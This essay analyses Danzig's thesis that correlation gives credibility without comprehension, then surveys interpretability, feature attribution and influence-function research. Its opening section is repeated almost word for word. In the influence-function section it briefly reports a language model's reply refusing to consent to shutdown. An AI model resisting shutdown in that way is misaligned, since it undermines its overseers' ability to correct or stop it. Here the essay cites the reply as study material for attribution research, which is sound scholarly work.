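# Can Systems That Work by Correlation Be Credible but Incomprehensible?

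## The claim that correlation gives credibility without comprehension

A barometer measures air pressure. Rain usually follows when the reading falls, so a falling reading is good reason to expect rain, even though it neither causes the rain nor explains it. A farmer can plan haymaking by a barometer for forty years without learning why low pressure and wet weather go together.

People rely on far larger systems in the same way. A baker treats the price of wheat as a fair guide to how scarce wheat is, without knowing which harvests, freight rates and rumours affected it. An office that has seen only a form grants or refuses a family a benefit. A traveller reads a menu using a translation program built on a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values that engineers fit to examples. Each system turns many inputs into one result, and the person who acts on that result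 could not explain how the system produced it. What gives that person good reason to believe the result, and what would understanding the process add?

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, the lawyer and former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig (2022) grouped the three systems together and argued that they are all opaque because they work by correlation. He wrote, "Correlations make conclusions credible; they do not make them comprehensible."

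### Danzig's argument

Danzig does not number the steps, but they go roughly like this:

1. Markets, the lower levels of bureaucracies, and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) take in the world only through narrow formats such as prices, ticked boxes and pixels.
2. They correlate these inputs: they find patterns, or check cases against patterns, without a theory of why the patterns hold.
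3. Correlation can support a conclusion without explaining it.
4. The inputs and calculations are so many that people have trouble tracing a result to its sources.
5. Opacity is therefore intrinsic to systems of this sort.

*Reduction* is turning rich facts into a narrow standard format and discarding the rest. A *correlation-based system* reaches results by finding or applying patterns among inputs, without needing a theory to explain them.

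For support without explanation, Danzig offers the barometer and also a vaccine. If a disease turns up less often in a vaccinated group than in a matched unvaccinated one, the vaccine probably works, and a statistician can put a number on the confidence without knowing how it works. (The vaccine is a slightly odd choice. Researchers match the two groups in order to rule out other causes, so the comparison says a good deal about causation. What it leaves out is the mechanism.)

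The word "correlate" describes all three systems only loosely. A network trained on European Union documents in French, English and German picks up statistical regularities, and its programmers need not speak any of those languages. A clerk who approves a form because the entries match the regulation is applying a pattern that somebody else set, without computing any statistics. Danzig calls this rule-following and exempts senior officials, who can add some thought about causes. Markets count as "purely correlative" because a price forms without anyone having to know what drives it.

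The description of machines will go out of date soonest. Danzig wrote in January 2022 that insight into causes remained exclusively human, but allowed in an endnote that the line between causal and correlative intelligence may turn out to be "illusory", since deep learning was already producing working code. A trained model might contain a *world model*, an internal representation of the state and laws of what it predicts, rather than a fit to past observations. Premise 2 would then be false of that model, even if the model remained hard to understand.

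Danzig treats three claims as one: that correlation-based systems are inherently opaque, that people cannot trace the sources of the systems' results, and that the systems remain credible despite both. Any one of these claims could be true while the others were false, and each needs different evidence.

### Opaque to whom?

Danzig calls opacity "intrinsic" to these systems on one page, but on the next says only that their correlative character "predisposes" them to it. Money, effort or better tools may overcome a predisposition. Danzig also holds that *all* intelligent systems are opaque, because people dismiss whatever they fully understand as "just computation". If that is right, a system that reasoned from causes would be opaque too, so correlation would not explain the opacity.

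The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t when X does not know at t every "epistemically relevant" element of it. Opacity therefore depends on both the agent and the time. One mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to count. And if mathematicians someday found exact solutions to an equation that scientists can now only simulate, Humphreys says the opacity would disappear. He also defined a stronger notion, *essential* opacity, in which X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. On his view, most large simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they involve too many computations, too fast, for any person or group to follow.

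Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles which elements of a simulation are relevant. If a simulation is divided into a few large stages, a scientist can know the outcome of each one, so the simulation is not opaque. But if the elements are single additions, it is doubtful that every one of them matters. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) offers a way to choose by tracing the whole worry about opacity to the human practice of justifying decisions. Someone whose credit card application fails wants the steps that would justify the refusal and has no use for a list of multiplications. The relevant steps therefore depend on what a person needs to do with the result, which is partly why Danzig treats subjects, users, partners and overseers of these systems separately.

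*Opacity* is a particular person's inability, at a particular time, to follow the steps that matter from inputs to result. It also comes in degrees, as San Pedro García (2024) argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*.

On this definition, opacity depends on the person as well as the process, so it is odd to call it "intrinsic". Even Humphreys's essential opacity, the closest thing to intrinsic opacity, depends partly on the nature of the person. To establish essential opacity, Danzig would have to show that no human, at any date and with any tools, could follow the steps that matter, and this does not follow from a large number of inputs.

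Two papers give Danzig some support. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, criticizes the usual accounts for attributing opacity to the limits of the observers, and argues that some opacity has other origins. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that researchers can have full access to a neural network's learning mechanism and still not understand the learning, which suggests that the method itself is a source of opacity. But the properties this paper identifies also limit what researchers understand about complex systems in nature. The papers therefore support calling the opacity "intrinsic" but give little support for attributing it to correlation.

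*Traceability* means being able to say which inputs a result came from and how much each contributed. Danzig gives two reasons to think it is missing. The first is the number of inputs, a practical obstacle that could shrink. The second is that intelligent systems produce emergent results, which "by definition" nobody can completely trace. But we can't learn from a definition whether the results of an actual market or model can be traced without examining that market or model.

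A result can also be explained even when its sources can't be traced. In a secret ballot, nobody can tell whose votes made up the winner's total, but every voter can see why the winner won and how many votes would have changed the result.

### Credible, comprehensible, both or neither

A result is *credible* to a person who has good reason to believe it. *Trust* is the separate matter of whether people actually believe it.

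The barometer is credible because of its *track record*, the observed rate at which its past results proved right. Correlation alone isn't enough, because a pattern found in one wet month, among dozens of patterns somebody tried, gives little reason to believe anything. The record also helps only while conditions stay similar. If someone carries the barometer up a mountain, the needle falls even in bright sunshine, because pressure drops with height. This is a *distribution shift*, a change that makes the cases a system now handles differ from those on which people built or tested it. So the claim that correlations make conclusions credible holds only for correlations with a good record, applied to cases like those in the record.

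*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. It bears on whether a track record is enough to justify belief, and scientists act as if something close to it were true. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) answers worries about opaque methods in astronomy partly by pointing out that researchers may establish trust in a method without understanding how it works.

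A result is *comprehensible* to a person who can understand why the system gave it and what the system would have given for different inputs. Danzig quotes an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, on a program that labels a picture as a cat. If asked why, the program could at best report that "cat" had the highest probability. People would prefer an explanation that mentions ears, paws and fur. Even that explanation is not enough unless they also learn what label the program would give if the ears were out of the frame.

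This second half of the definition is harder to meet. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may still be unable to see which earlier values were the *reason* for a later one, or to say what would have followed had one of them been different. The real case behind this example is a British climate model that predicted an average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can explain in outline where the figure came from by citing the starting conditions, the model's equations, and tests that the program solves them properly. But without rerunning the model, it is extremely hard to work out how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently.

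Credibility and comprehensibility can therefore occur together, separately, or not at all.

| | Comprehensible | Not comprehensible |
|---|---|---|
| **Credible** | A shop receipt, to a customer who can add it up | A falling barometer, to a farmer who knows its record and no meteorology |
| **Not credible** | A national harvest total that adds up inflated provincial reports | A top credit rating on a bond built from subprime mortgages in 2007, to an ordinary investor |

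Credibility and comprehensibility are relative to a person, so the same object can belong in different cells for different people. A meteorologist would put the barometer one column to the left because they understand how it works.

The harvest total is a real case, which the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). In Maoist China, provincial statistics systematically exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took crops accordingly, and more than 30 million people starved. A total of this kind is easy to understand because it is a sum, so if one province had reported a smaller harvest, the total would have fallen by exactly that amount. But understanding the sum gave nobody any reason to believe the reports.

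Investors trusted the mortgage bonds, although the bonds were neither credible nor comprehensible. Danzig notes that many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on the opacity of securities built from subprime mortgages, and treats the bonds' AAA label as mislabelled data. If these bonds are a fair example, people's willingness to rely on an opaque result is weak evidence that the result deserves their trust.

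### Lossy summaries

A more recent version of Danzig's comparison hardly relies on correlation. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) describe markets, democracies and bureaucracies as producing "lossy (i.e., incomplete, selective, and uninvertible) but useful representations", and place large AI models in the same category. A price, an election result and a GDP figure each summarize a vast amount of individual knowledge and action. "Uninvertible" means that nobody can recover those details from the summary. For example, a drought or a dock strike could have produced the same wheat price, and a baker who sees only the price cannot tell which one did.

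Farrell and Shalizi develop this comparison in 2026 using *coarse-graining*, a term from complexity science for replacing something complicated with a simpler picture that keeps its main features. Even macaques do this when they exchange signals of submission, which add up to a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so that each animal doesn't have to remember every fight. Their version of the comparison is not independent of Danzig's, whose acknowledgments thank Farrell for sharing his thinking about markets and bureaucracies.

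Danzig does seem to disagree with Farrell and Shalizi about comprehension. Danzig holds that systems like markets produce results that people cannot comprehend, while Farrell and Shalizi hold that coarse-grainings make social relationships comprehensible at the scale of millions of people. I think most of the conflict goes away once we specify what people can or cannot comprehend.

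## The claim that correlation gives credibility without comprehension

A barometer measures air pressure. Rain usually follows when the reading falls, so a falling reading is a good reason to expect rain. The reading neither causes nor explains the rain. A farmer can use a barometer to plan haymaking for forty years without learning why low pressure and wet weather go together.

People rely on far larger systems in the same way. A baker treats the price of wheat as a fair guide to how scarce wheat is, without knowing which harvests, freight rates and rumours affected it. An office grants or refuses a family a benefit after seeing only a form. A traveller reads a menu through a translation program built on a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values that engineers fit to examples. Each system turns many inputs into one result, and the person who acts on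 that result could not say how it arose. What gives that person good reason to believe the result, and what would understanding add?

In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, the lawyer and former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig (2022) grouped the three systems together and argued that they are all opaque because they work by correlation: "Correlations make conclusions credible; they do not make them comprehensible."

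### Danzig's argument

Danzig does not number the steps, but they go roughly like this:

1. Markets, the lower levels of bureaucracies, and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) take in the world only through narrow formats such as prices, ticked boxes and pixels.
2. They correlate these inputs: they find patterns, or check cases against patterns, without a theory of why the patterns hold.
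3. Correlation can support a conclusion without explaining it.
4. The inputs and calculations are so many that people have trouble tracing a result to its sources.
5. Opacity is therefore intrinsic to systems of this sort.

*Reduction* is turning rich facts into a narrow standard format and discarding the rest. A *correlation-based system* reaches results by finding or applying patterns among inputs, without needing a theory to explain them.

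For support without explanation, Danzig offers the barometer and also a vaccine. If a disease turns up less often in a vaccinated group than in a matched unvaccinated one, the vaccine probably works, and a statistician can put a number on the confidence without knowing how it works. (The vaccine is a slightly odd choice. Researchers match the two groups in order to rule out other causes, so the comparison is decent evidence about causation. What it leaves out is the mechanism.)

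The word "correlate" must be used loosely to cover all three systems. A network trained on European Union documents in French, English and German picks up statistical regularities, and its programmers need not speak any of those languages. A clerk who approves a form because the entries match the regulation is applying a pattern that somebody else set, without computing any statistics. Danzig calls this rule-following and exempts senior officials, who can give some thought to causes. Markets count as "purely correlative" because a price forms without anyone having to know what drives it.

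The description of machines will become outdated soonest. Danzig wrote in January 2022 that only humans had insight into causes, but he acknowledged in an endnote that the line between causal and correlative intelligence may turn out to be "illusory", since deep learning was already producing working code. A trained model might contain a *world model*, an internal representation of the state and laws of what it predicts, rather than a fit to past observations. Premise 2 would then be false of the trained model, even if the model remained hard to understand.

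Danzig treats three claims as one: that opacity is intrinsic to correlation-based systems, that people cannot trace the sources of the systems' results, and that the systems remain credible despite both. Any one of these claims could be true while the others were false.

### Opaque to whom?

Danzig calls opacity "intrinsic" to these systems on one page, but on the next says only that their correlative character "predisposes" them to it. Money, effort or better tools might overcome a predisposition. Danzig also holds that *all* intelligent systems are opaque, because people dismiss whatever they fully understand as "just computation". If that is right, a system that reasoned from causes would be opaque too, so correlation would not explain the opacity.

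The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque, relative to an agent X at a time t, when X does not know at t every "epistemically relevant" element of it. Opacity therefore depends on both the agent and the time. One mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to count. And if mathematicians someday found exact solutions to an equation that scientists can now only simulate, the opacity would, on Humphreys's account, disappear, though the equation would not have changed. Humphreys also defined a stronger notion, *essential* opacity, in which X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are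 too many and too fast for any person or group to follow.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles which elements are relevant. If a simulation is divided into a few large stages, a scientist can know the outcome of each one, so the simulation is not opaque. If it is divided into single additions, it becomes doubtful that every addition matters. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) suggests a way to choose by tracing the whole worry about opacity to the human practice of justifying decisions. Someone whose credit card application fails wants the steps that would justify the refusal, not a list of multiplications. So the steps that matter depend on what a person needs to do with the result, which is partly why Danzig treats subjects, users, partners and overseers of these systems separately.

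A system is *opaque* to a particular person at a particular time when that person cannot follow the steps that matter from its inputs to its result. Opacity also comes in degrees, as San Pedro García (2024) argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*.

On this definition, opacity is relative to a person, so "intrinsic opacity" is a strange phrase. The closest thing to it is Humphreys's essential opacity, which still depends on the nature of the person as well as on the process. To establish essential opacity, Danzig would have to show that no human, at any date and with any tools, could follow the steps that matter, and a large number of inputs does not show that.

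Danzig's view has some support. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that the usual accounts attribute opacity to the limits of observers, and argues that some opacity has other origins. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly argues that researchers can have full access to a neural network's learning mechanism and still not understand the learning, which suggests that the method itself is a source of opacity. But the properties it describes also limit what researchers understand about complex systems in nature. The two papers therefore support calling the opacity "intrinsic" but give little support for attributing it to "correlation".

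*Traceability* is the ability to identify which inputs a result came from and how much each contributed. Danzig gives two reasons to think it is missing. The first is the number of inputs, a practical obstacle that could shrink. The second is that intelligent systems produce emergent results, which "by definition" nobody can completely trace. Someone still has to examine an actual market or model to find out whether its results can be completely traced, because a definition cannot settle that.

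We can still explain a result after losing track of its sources. In a secret ballot, nobody can say whose votes made up the winner's total, but every voter can see why the winner won and how many votes would have changed the result.

### Credible, comprehensible, both or neither

A result is *credible* to a person who has good reason to believe it. Credibility differs from *trust*, which is whether people actually believe the result.

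The barometer is credible because of its *track record*, the rate at which its past results proved right. Correlation alone is not enough, because a pattern found in one wet month, among dozens that somebody tried, gives little reason to believe anything. The record also helps only while conditions stay similar. If someone carries the barometer up a mountain, the needle falls even in sunshine, because pressure drops with height. This is a *distribution shift*, a change that makes the cases a system now meets differ from those on which people built or tested it. Danzig's sentence therefore leaves out a condition, since correlations make conclusions credible only if they have a good record, and only for cases like those in the record.

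Whether a track record is enough to justify belief is a question about *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. Scientists often act as if something close to this view were true. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that people may establish trust in a method without understanding how it works.

A result is *comprehensible* to a person who can grasp why the system gave it and what the system would have given if the inputs had been different. Danzig quotes an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, on a program whose only available reason for labeling a picture as a cat is that "cat" had the highest probability. People would rather hear about ears, paws and fur. Even that explanation wouldn't make the result comprehensible unless they could tell from it what would happen to the label if the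 ears were out of the frame.

Knowing what would have happened under different conditions is the hard part. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may still be unable to tell which earlier values were the *reason* for a later one, or what would have followed had one of them been different. Beisbart's real example is a British climate model that predicted an average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can explain this figure in outline by citing the starting conditions, the model's equations, and tests of whether the program solves them properly. But it is extremely hard to work out how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently.

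Credibility and comprehensibility can therefore occur together, separately, or not at all.

| | Comprehensible | Not comprehensible |
|---|---|---|
| **Credible** | A shop receipt, to a customer who can add it up | A falling barometer, to a farmer who knows its record and no meteorology |
| **Not credible** | A national harvest total that adds up inflated provincial reports | A top credit rating on a bond built from subprime mortgages in 2007, to an ordinary investor |

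Credibility and comprehensibility both depend on the person, so the same object can belong in different cells for different people. A meteorologist, for example, would put the barometer one column to the left.

The inflated harvests are a real case, which the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). In Maoist China, provincial statistics systematically exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A total of this kind is easy to follow because it is a sum. If one province had reported a smaller harvest, the total would have fallen by exactly the difference. But being able to follow the sum gave nobody any reason to believe the reports.

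Investors trusted bonds built from subprime mortgages, even though they didn't understand the bonds and the bonds weren't credible. Danzig notes that many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on the opacity of these securities, and treats their AAA label as mislabelled data. People's willingness to rely on an opaque result is weak evidence that the result is reliable.

### Lossy summaries

A more recent version of the comparison relies little on correlation. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes markets, democracies and bureaucracies as relying on "lossy (i.e., incomplete, selective, and uninvertible) but useful representations", and groups large AI models with them. A price, an election result and a GDP figure each compress a vast amount of individual knowledge and action. "Uninvertible" means that nobody can recover the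 details from the summary. The same wheat price could result from a drought or a dock strike, and the baker cannot tell which from the price.

Farrell and Shalizi develop this comparison using an idea from complexity science called *coarse-graining*, which means replacing something complicated with a simpler picture that keeps only its main features. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission that add up to a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so each animal doesn't have to remember every fight. The two versions of the comparison are not independent, since Danzig thanks Farrell in the acknowledgments for sharing ideas about markets and bureaucracies.

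Danzig argues that these systems produce results people cannot comprehend, while Farrell and Shalizi argue that coarse-grainings make social relationships comprehensible at the scale of millions of people. Most of this apparent conflict disappears once it is clear what the person is trying to comprehend. The wheat price, for example, helps a baker understand the state of the wheat trade, but not how the price came about.

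A deeper difference is that Danzig attributes the two harms to separate causes ("correlation reduces comprehension, reductionism increases resentment"), whereas in nineteenth-century Chicago reduction alone caused both. Merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers need not inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators then blended good grain with worse until the mixture only just qualified for a better grade, and kept the gain. Farmers felt that somebody was robbing them but struggled to explain how. The grading rule involved no statistical learning, but the farmers could not get at the information that the grades left out.

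Farrell and Shalizi hold that people with the right access to a language model and its training texts can trace an output back to individual sources. They still call such models opaque, because how the models compress what they take in is so obscure. If they are right, an output could remain incomprehensible even with a complete list of its sources.

Coarse-graining also limits credibility in a way the barometer example does not show. Farrell and Shalizi point out that a statistical model achieves good average performance partly by doing worse in rare situations, and that its output may not indicate when a situation is rare. Institutions have the same weakness. According to Farrell and colleagues, central banks before 2008 reduced the financial economy to a few key variables. Those variables looked stable while trouble built up in the housing market, which the central banks were paying little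 attention to.

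## How a trained model combines its inputs, and how far they can be traced

Tracing a result back to its inputs can fail even in a model that has only two of them. Suppose two thermometers hang side by side in a greenhouse, and a gardener wants to predict the air temperature y from their readings, x1 and x2. A linear regression multiplies each reading by a number, called its weight, and adds the results:

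prediction = w1·x1 + w2·x2

To fit the regression, the gardener picks the weights that would have given the smallest errors on past data. If x1, x2 and y were equal on every day of the record, the weights (1, 0) would predict y perfectly by copying the first thermometer. The weights (0, 1) would do just as well by copying the second, and (0.5, 0.5) by averaging the two. The weights (3, −2) would also work, because three times a number minus twice the same number is the number itself. Any two weights that add up to 1 would predict y perfectly. Ten more years of matching readings would not narrow the choice.

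Then one morning the first thermometer reads 1 and the second reads 0.

| Weights | Prediction when both read 1 | Prediction when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 3 |

All four models had the same perfect track record, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. A single day on which the thermometers differ and the gardener knows the true temperature would be enough to choose between them. If the temperature that morning was 1, only (1, 0) fits both the old days and the new one.

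All of these models are easy to read. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses linear regression as its example of a model whose relations a person can read directly. With both thermometers at 1, the (3, −2) model adds 3 for the first and subtracts 2 for the second, and that is all the arithmetic it does. But the gardener cannot tell from the record whether those two numbers correspond to anything in the greenhouse.

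Inputs seldom match perfectly in real data, but they often overlap enough for many different models to fit about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people report the same facts about a death but tell very different stories. If a researcher has 30 variables and wants a regression on five of them, there are about 140,000 sets to choose from, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman illustrated this with three equations. No variable appears in all three, and only the eighth appears in two, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other, so which variables seem to matter depends on which equation happens to have the lowest error. As Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, this was one of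 Breiman's main arguments against statisticians who hoped to identify the process that had generated their data.

### What training does to the weights

A neural network starts from the same weighted sum. Each unit, called a neuron, adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The results become the inputs to the next layer of neurons, and so on up to the output. Without the nonlinear function, all the layers together would compute a single weighted sum, and the network would be a linear regression.

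Two neurons can show what the nonlinear step changes. Suppose one computes x1 − x2 and the other computes x2 − x1, each replaces a negative total with zero, and the two results are added. The output is the gap between the two thermometer readings. Raising the first reading by a degree raises the output by 1 when the readings are 5 and 3, but lowers it by 1 when they are 3 and 5. The effect of changing x1 therefore depends on x2, and a large network has interactions like this in every layer.

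Engineers set the weights by gradient descent. They show the network an example, measure the error, work out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced that error, and move every weight a small step in the better direction. Then they repeat this with the next example.

In the thermometer example, both weights start at 0 and the model trains on a day when both readings and the temperature are 1. It predicts 0, which is too low, so with squared error and a step size of 0.1, training raises each weight to 0.2. A second identical day adds 0.12 to each, a third adds 0.072, and the weights settle at (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (5, 0) instead, they end at (3, −2). Each update changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. The negative weight is therefore left over from the starting point and doesn't come from any day in the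 record.

Breiman saw something similar in a small real network, which he trained 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time. He found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data.

In a large network, one example can slightly change a huge number of weights at once. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* points out that the size of each change may depend on all the current weights. Those weights depend on the examples that came earlier, so no weight comes from a single source.

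An engineer could still log every nudge. A weight's final value is exactly its starting value plus all the nudges, so in principle the log could account for the whole value. But the log wouldn't show how much each example mattered, or what the weights would have been without it. In the greenhouse, the first day added 0.2 and the second added 0.12, although the two days were identical. If the gardener had left out the first day, the second would have added 0.2.

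### The finished model and the learning process

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* distinguishes *prediction opacity*, which concerns the patterns that a finished network encodes, from *learning opacity*, which concerns how training produced them. Creel similarly points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns.

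Prediction opacity can persist even when nothing about a network is secret. Duede notes that every weight can be inspected and that a computer can carry out all the arithmetic. People generally lack a translation of that arithmetic into terms that describe the thing the network predicts. Researchers who reverse-engineer networks are trying to supply one.

Because of learning opacity, even researchers with full access often cannot predict how a training run will go until they run it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* describes an image classification network that converged with one scheme for drawing random starting weights but not with another, though the schemes differed in only one parameter. In another experiment, an imperceptible change to one training image flipped the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

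Breiman's work on decision trees gives examples of each kind of opacity without much of the other. A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of simple questions, and Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability. When he showed a roomful of Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials, one of them spotted District N and remarked that he had known those guys "were dragging their feet." Yet removing a random 2–3% of the training cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. A judge can follow such a tree easily and still have no idea why training produced that tree and not another. A random forest has the opposite problem. The recipe is short: grow perhaps 100 trees, with some randomness in each, and let them vote. But Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability, because following a vote through 100 trees is a Herculean task. (People use forests anyway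 because they predict better. On one set of breast cancer data, the error fell from 5.9% with a single tree to 2.9% with a forest.)

### Crediting the input features

Feature attribution divides the credit for one output of a trained model among the model's inputs. Many tools do this with *Shapley values*, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants. An applicant with ordinary income and savings gets 20 points, the baseline. Ana has a high income and large savings, and gets 80. If the bank gives the model Ana's income but ordinary savings, the score is 50. With Ana's savings but ordinary income, it is 30.

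If we add Ana's income first, it contributes 30 points and her savings then contribute another 30. If we add her savings first, they contribute 10 and her income then contributes 50. Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the possible orders, so income gets 40 and savings get 20. These add up to 60, the difference between Ana's score and the baseline.

Income alone added 30 points and savings alone added 10. The combination added another 20, which the averaging split equally between them. That equal split is a convention, and nothing in the model assigns 10 of those 20 points to income.

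When both thermometers read 1 and the baseline is 0, the Shapley values equal each model's weights. The four models therefore get four different attributions, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2), and each correctly describes its model.

People usually want more from an attribution than a division of credit. Ana may want to know whether a higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods cannot be relied on for questions like this. The family includes SHAP, the best-known tool based on Shapley values, and a method called Integrated Gradients. Its members have two properties:

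- *Completeness*: the credits add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's credit depends only on its own function.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes cases outside the range of values the person is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to behave in any given way inside that range while varying freely outside it. Moderately sized neural networks easily meet the second condition.

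Given all this, for any two rival hypotheses about how the output responds to a feature within the range, such as "it rises" and "it falls", no rule that uses only the credits can be guaranteed to choose between them better than a coin toss. In the paper's terms, specificity is at most one minus sensitivity, where both are worst-case rates over all the models that fit each hypothesis.

Two models with a single feature, income, show why. Ben's income is 5, in some unit, and the baseline is 0. Model A's score starts at 50 for an income of 0, falls to 40 at 4, then rises through 50 at 5 to 60 at 6. Model B's score does the reverse, rising from 50 to 60 at 4, then falling through 50 at 5 to 40 at 6. By completeness, the credit for income is the score at 5 minus the score at 0, which is zero in both models. Yet a raise would increase Ben's score under A and lower it under B. Income therefore affects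 the score in both models, although a credit of zero naturally suggests that it doesn't.

People do make this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patient survival.

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out better results on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared what the attributions suggested with what happened when they varied a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the model was sensitive to it at all. Simpler methods that use only inputs near the case being explained sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as chance.

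The methods do work for linear models, and the plain gradient gives the right answer about very small changes. For everything else, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times with different inputs. If Ben wants to know what a raise would do to his score, the bank can enter a higher income and see how the score changes. This does identify a cause, in the sense that changing one input while holding the others fixed changes the output.

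It is a cause inside the model, though. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no amount of accuracy turns such an explanation into knowledge of how the world works. Reliability tests compare a model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model, so neither examines the mechanism that produced the outcomes. The (3, −2) model was perfectly reliable on every day of the record, and a faithful explanation of it gives the second thermometer a weight of −2, but this doesn't show that warming the second thermometer cools the greenhouse. Oh and Jin allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis worth testing, if outside evidence supports it.

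Sometimes it is better to assign credit to groups of features than to each feature separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that give credit to groups. In the thermometer example, the four models divide the credit between x1 and x2 differently, but the pair's total is exactly 1 in every model.

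### Crediting the training data

The thermometer readings are inputs at the moment of prediction. The examples that shaped a trained model's weights are also inputs, and training-data attribution tries to identify which of them a given output came from. Farrell and Shalizi claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people with the right access can do this kind of tracing, linking a language model's output to individual texts and authors. They support the claim by citing *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

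An *influence function* estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or slightly less. An average is about the simplest model there is. Suppose 99 numbers have an average of 10, and someone adds the number 110. The influence function divides the new number's distance from the average, 100, by 99, which gives an estimated increase of about 1.01. The true increase is exactly 1. The estimate takes little computation because the average doesn't have to be recomputed, and it is nearly right because one number in a hundred is a small change.

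For a network, the formula is

influence on the weights = −H⁻¹ · g

Here g is the gradient of the example's error, which measures how the error changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of how the total error curves as the weights change, with one row and one column for every weight. Grosse and colleagues worked with language models of up to 52 billion weights, so nobody could write down or invert the table, and much of their paper is about approximating it.

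One example is a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". One of them was about bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. The larger model seems to have drawn on texts with a similar theme, even when they shared few words with the reply.

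Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes training has reached a single best set of weights. Large networks usually have many equally good sets, and engineers stop training before reaching any of them. The formula already fails for the greenhouse regression, where two identical inputs leave H without an inverse. Earlier work had also found that influence functions for neural networks poorly predict the results of actual retraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore make a more modest estimate of how the finished model would respond to a small push from an example while staying close to its present weights and outputs. This is still a causal question, but it differs from asking what would have happened if the example had never been in the training data.

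So the citation only partly supports Farrell and Shalizi. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training text, and they found that the influence on a typical output was spread over many passages rather than concentrated in a few. Even a perfect version of the method would often return a very long list of authors.

A much simpler approach is to search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds word-for-word matches between a language model's answer and its entire training data, which for the largest model covered meant 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). An index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a search takes seconds. The tool keeps the longer and rarer matches, fetches up to ten snippets for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. When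 the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

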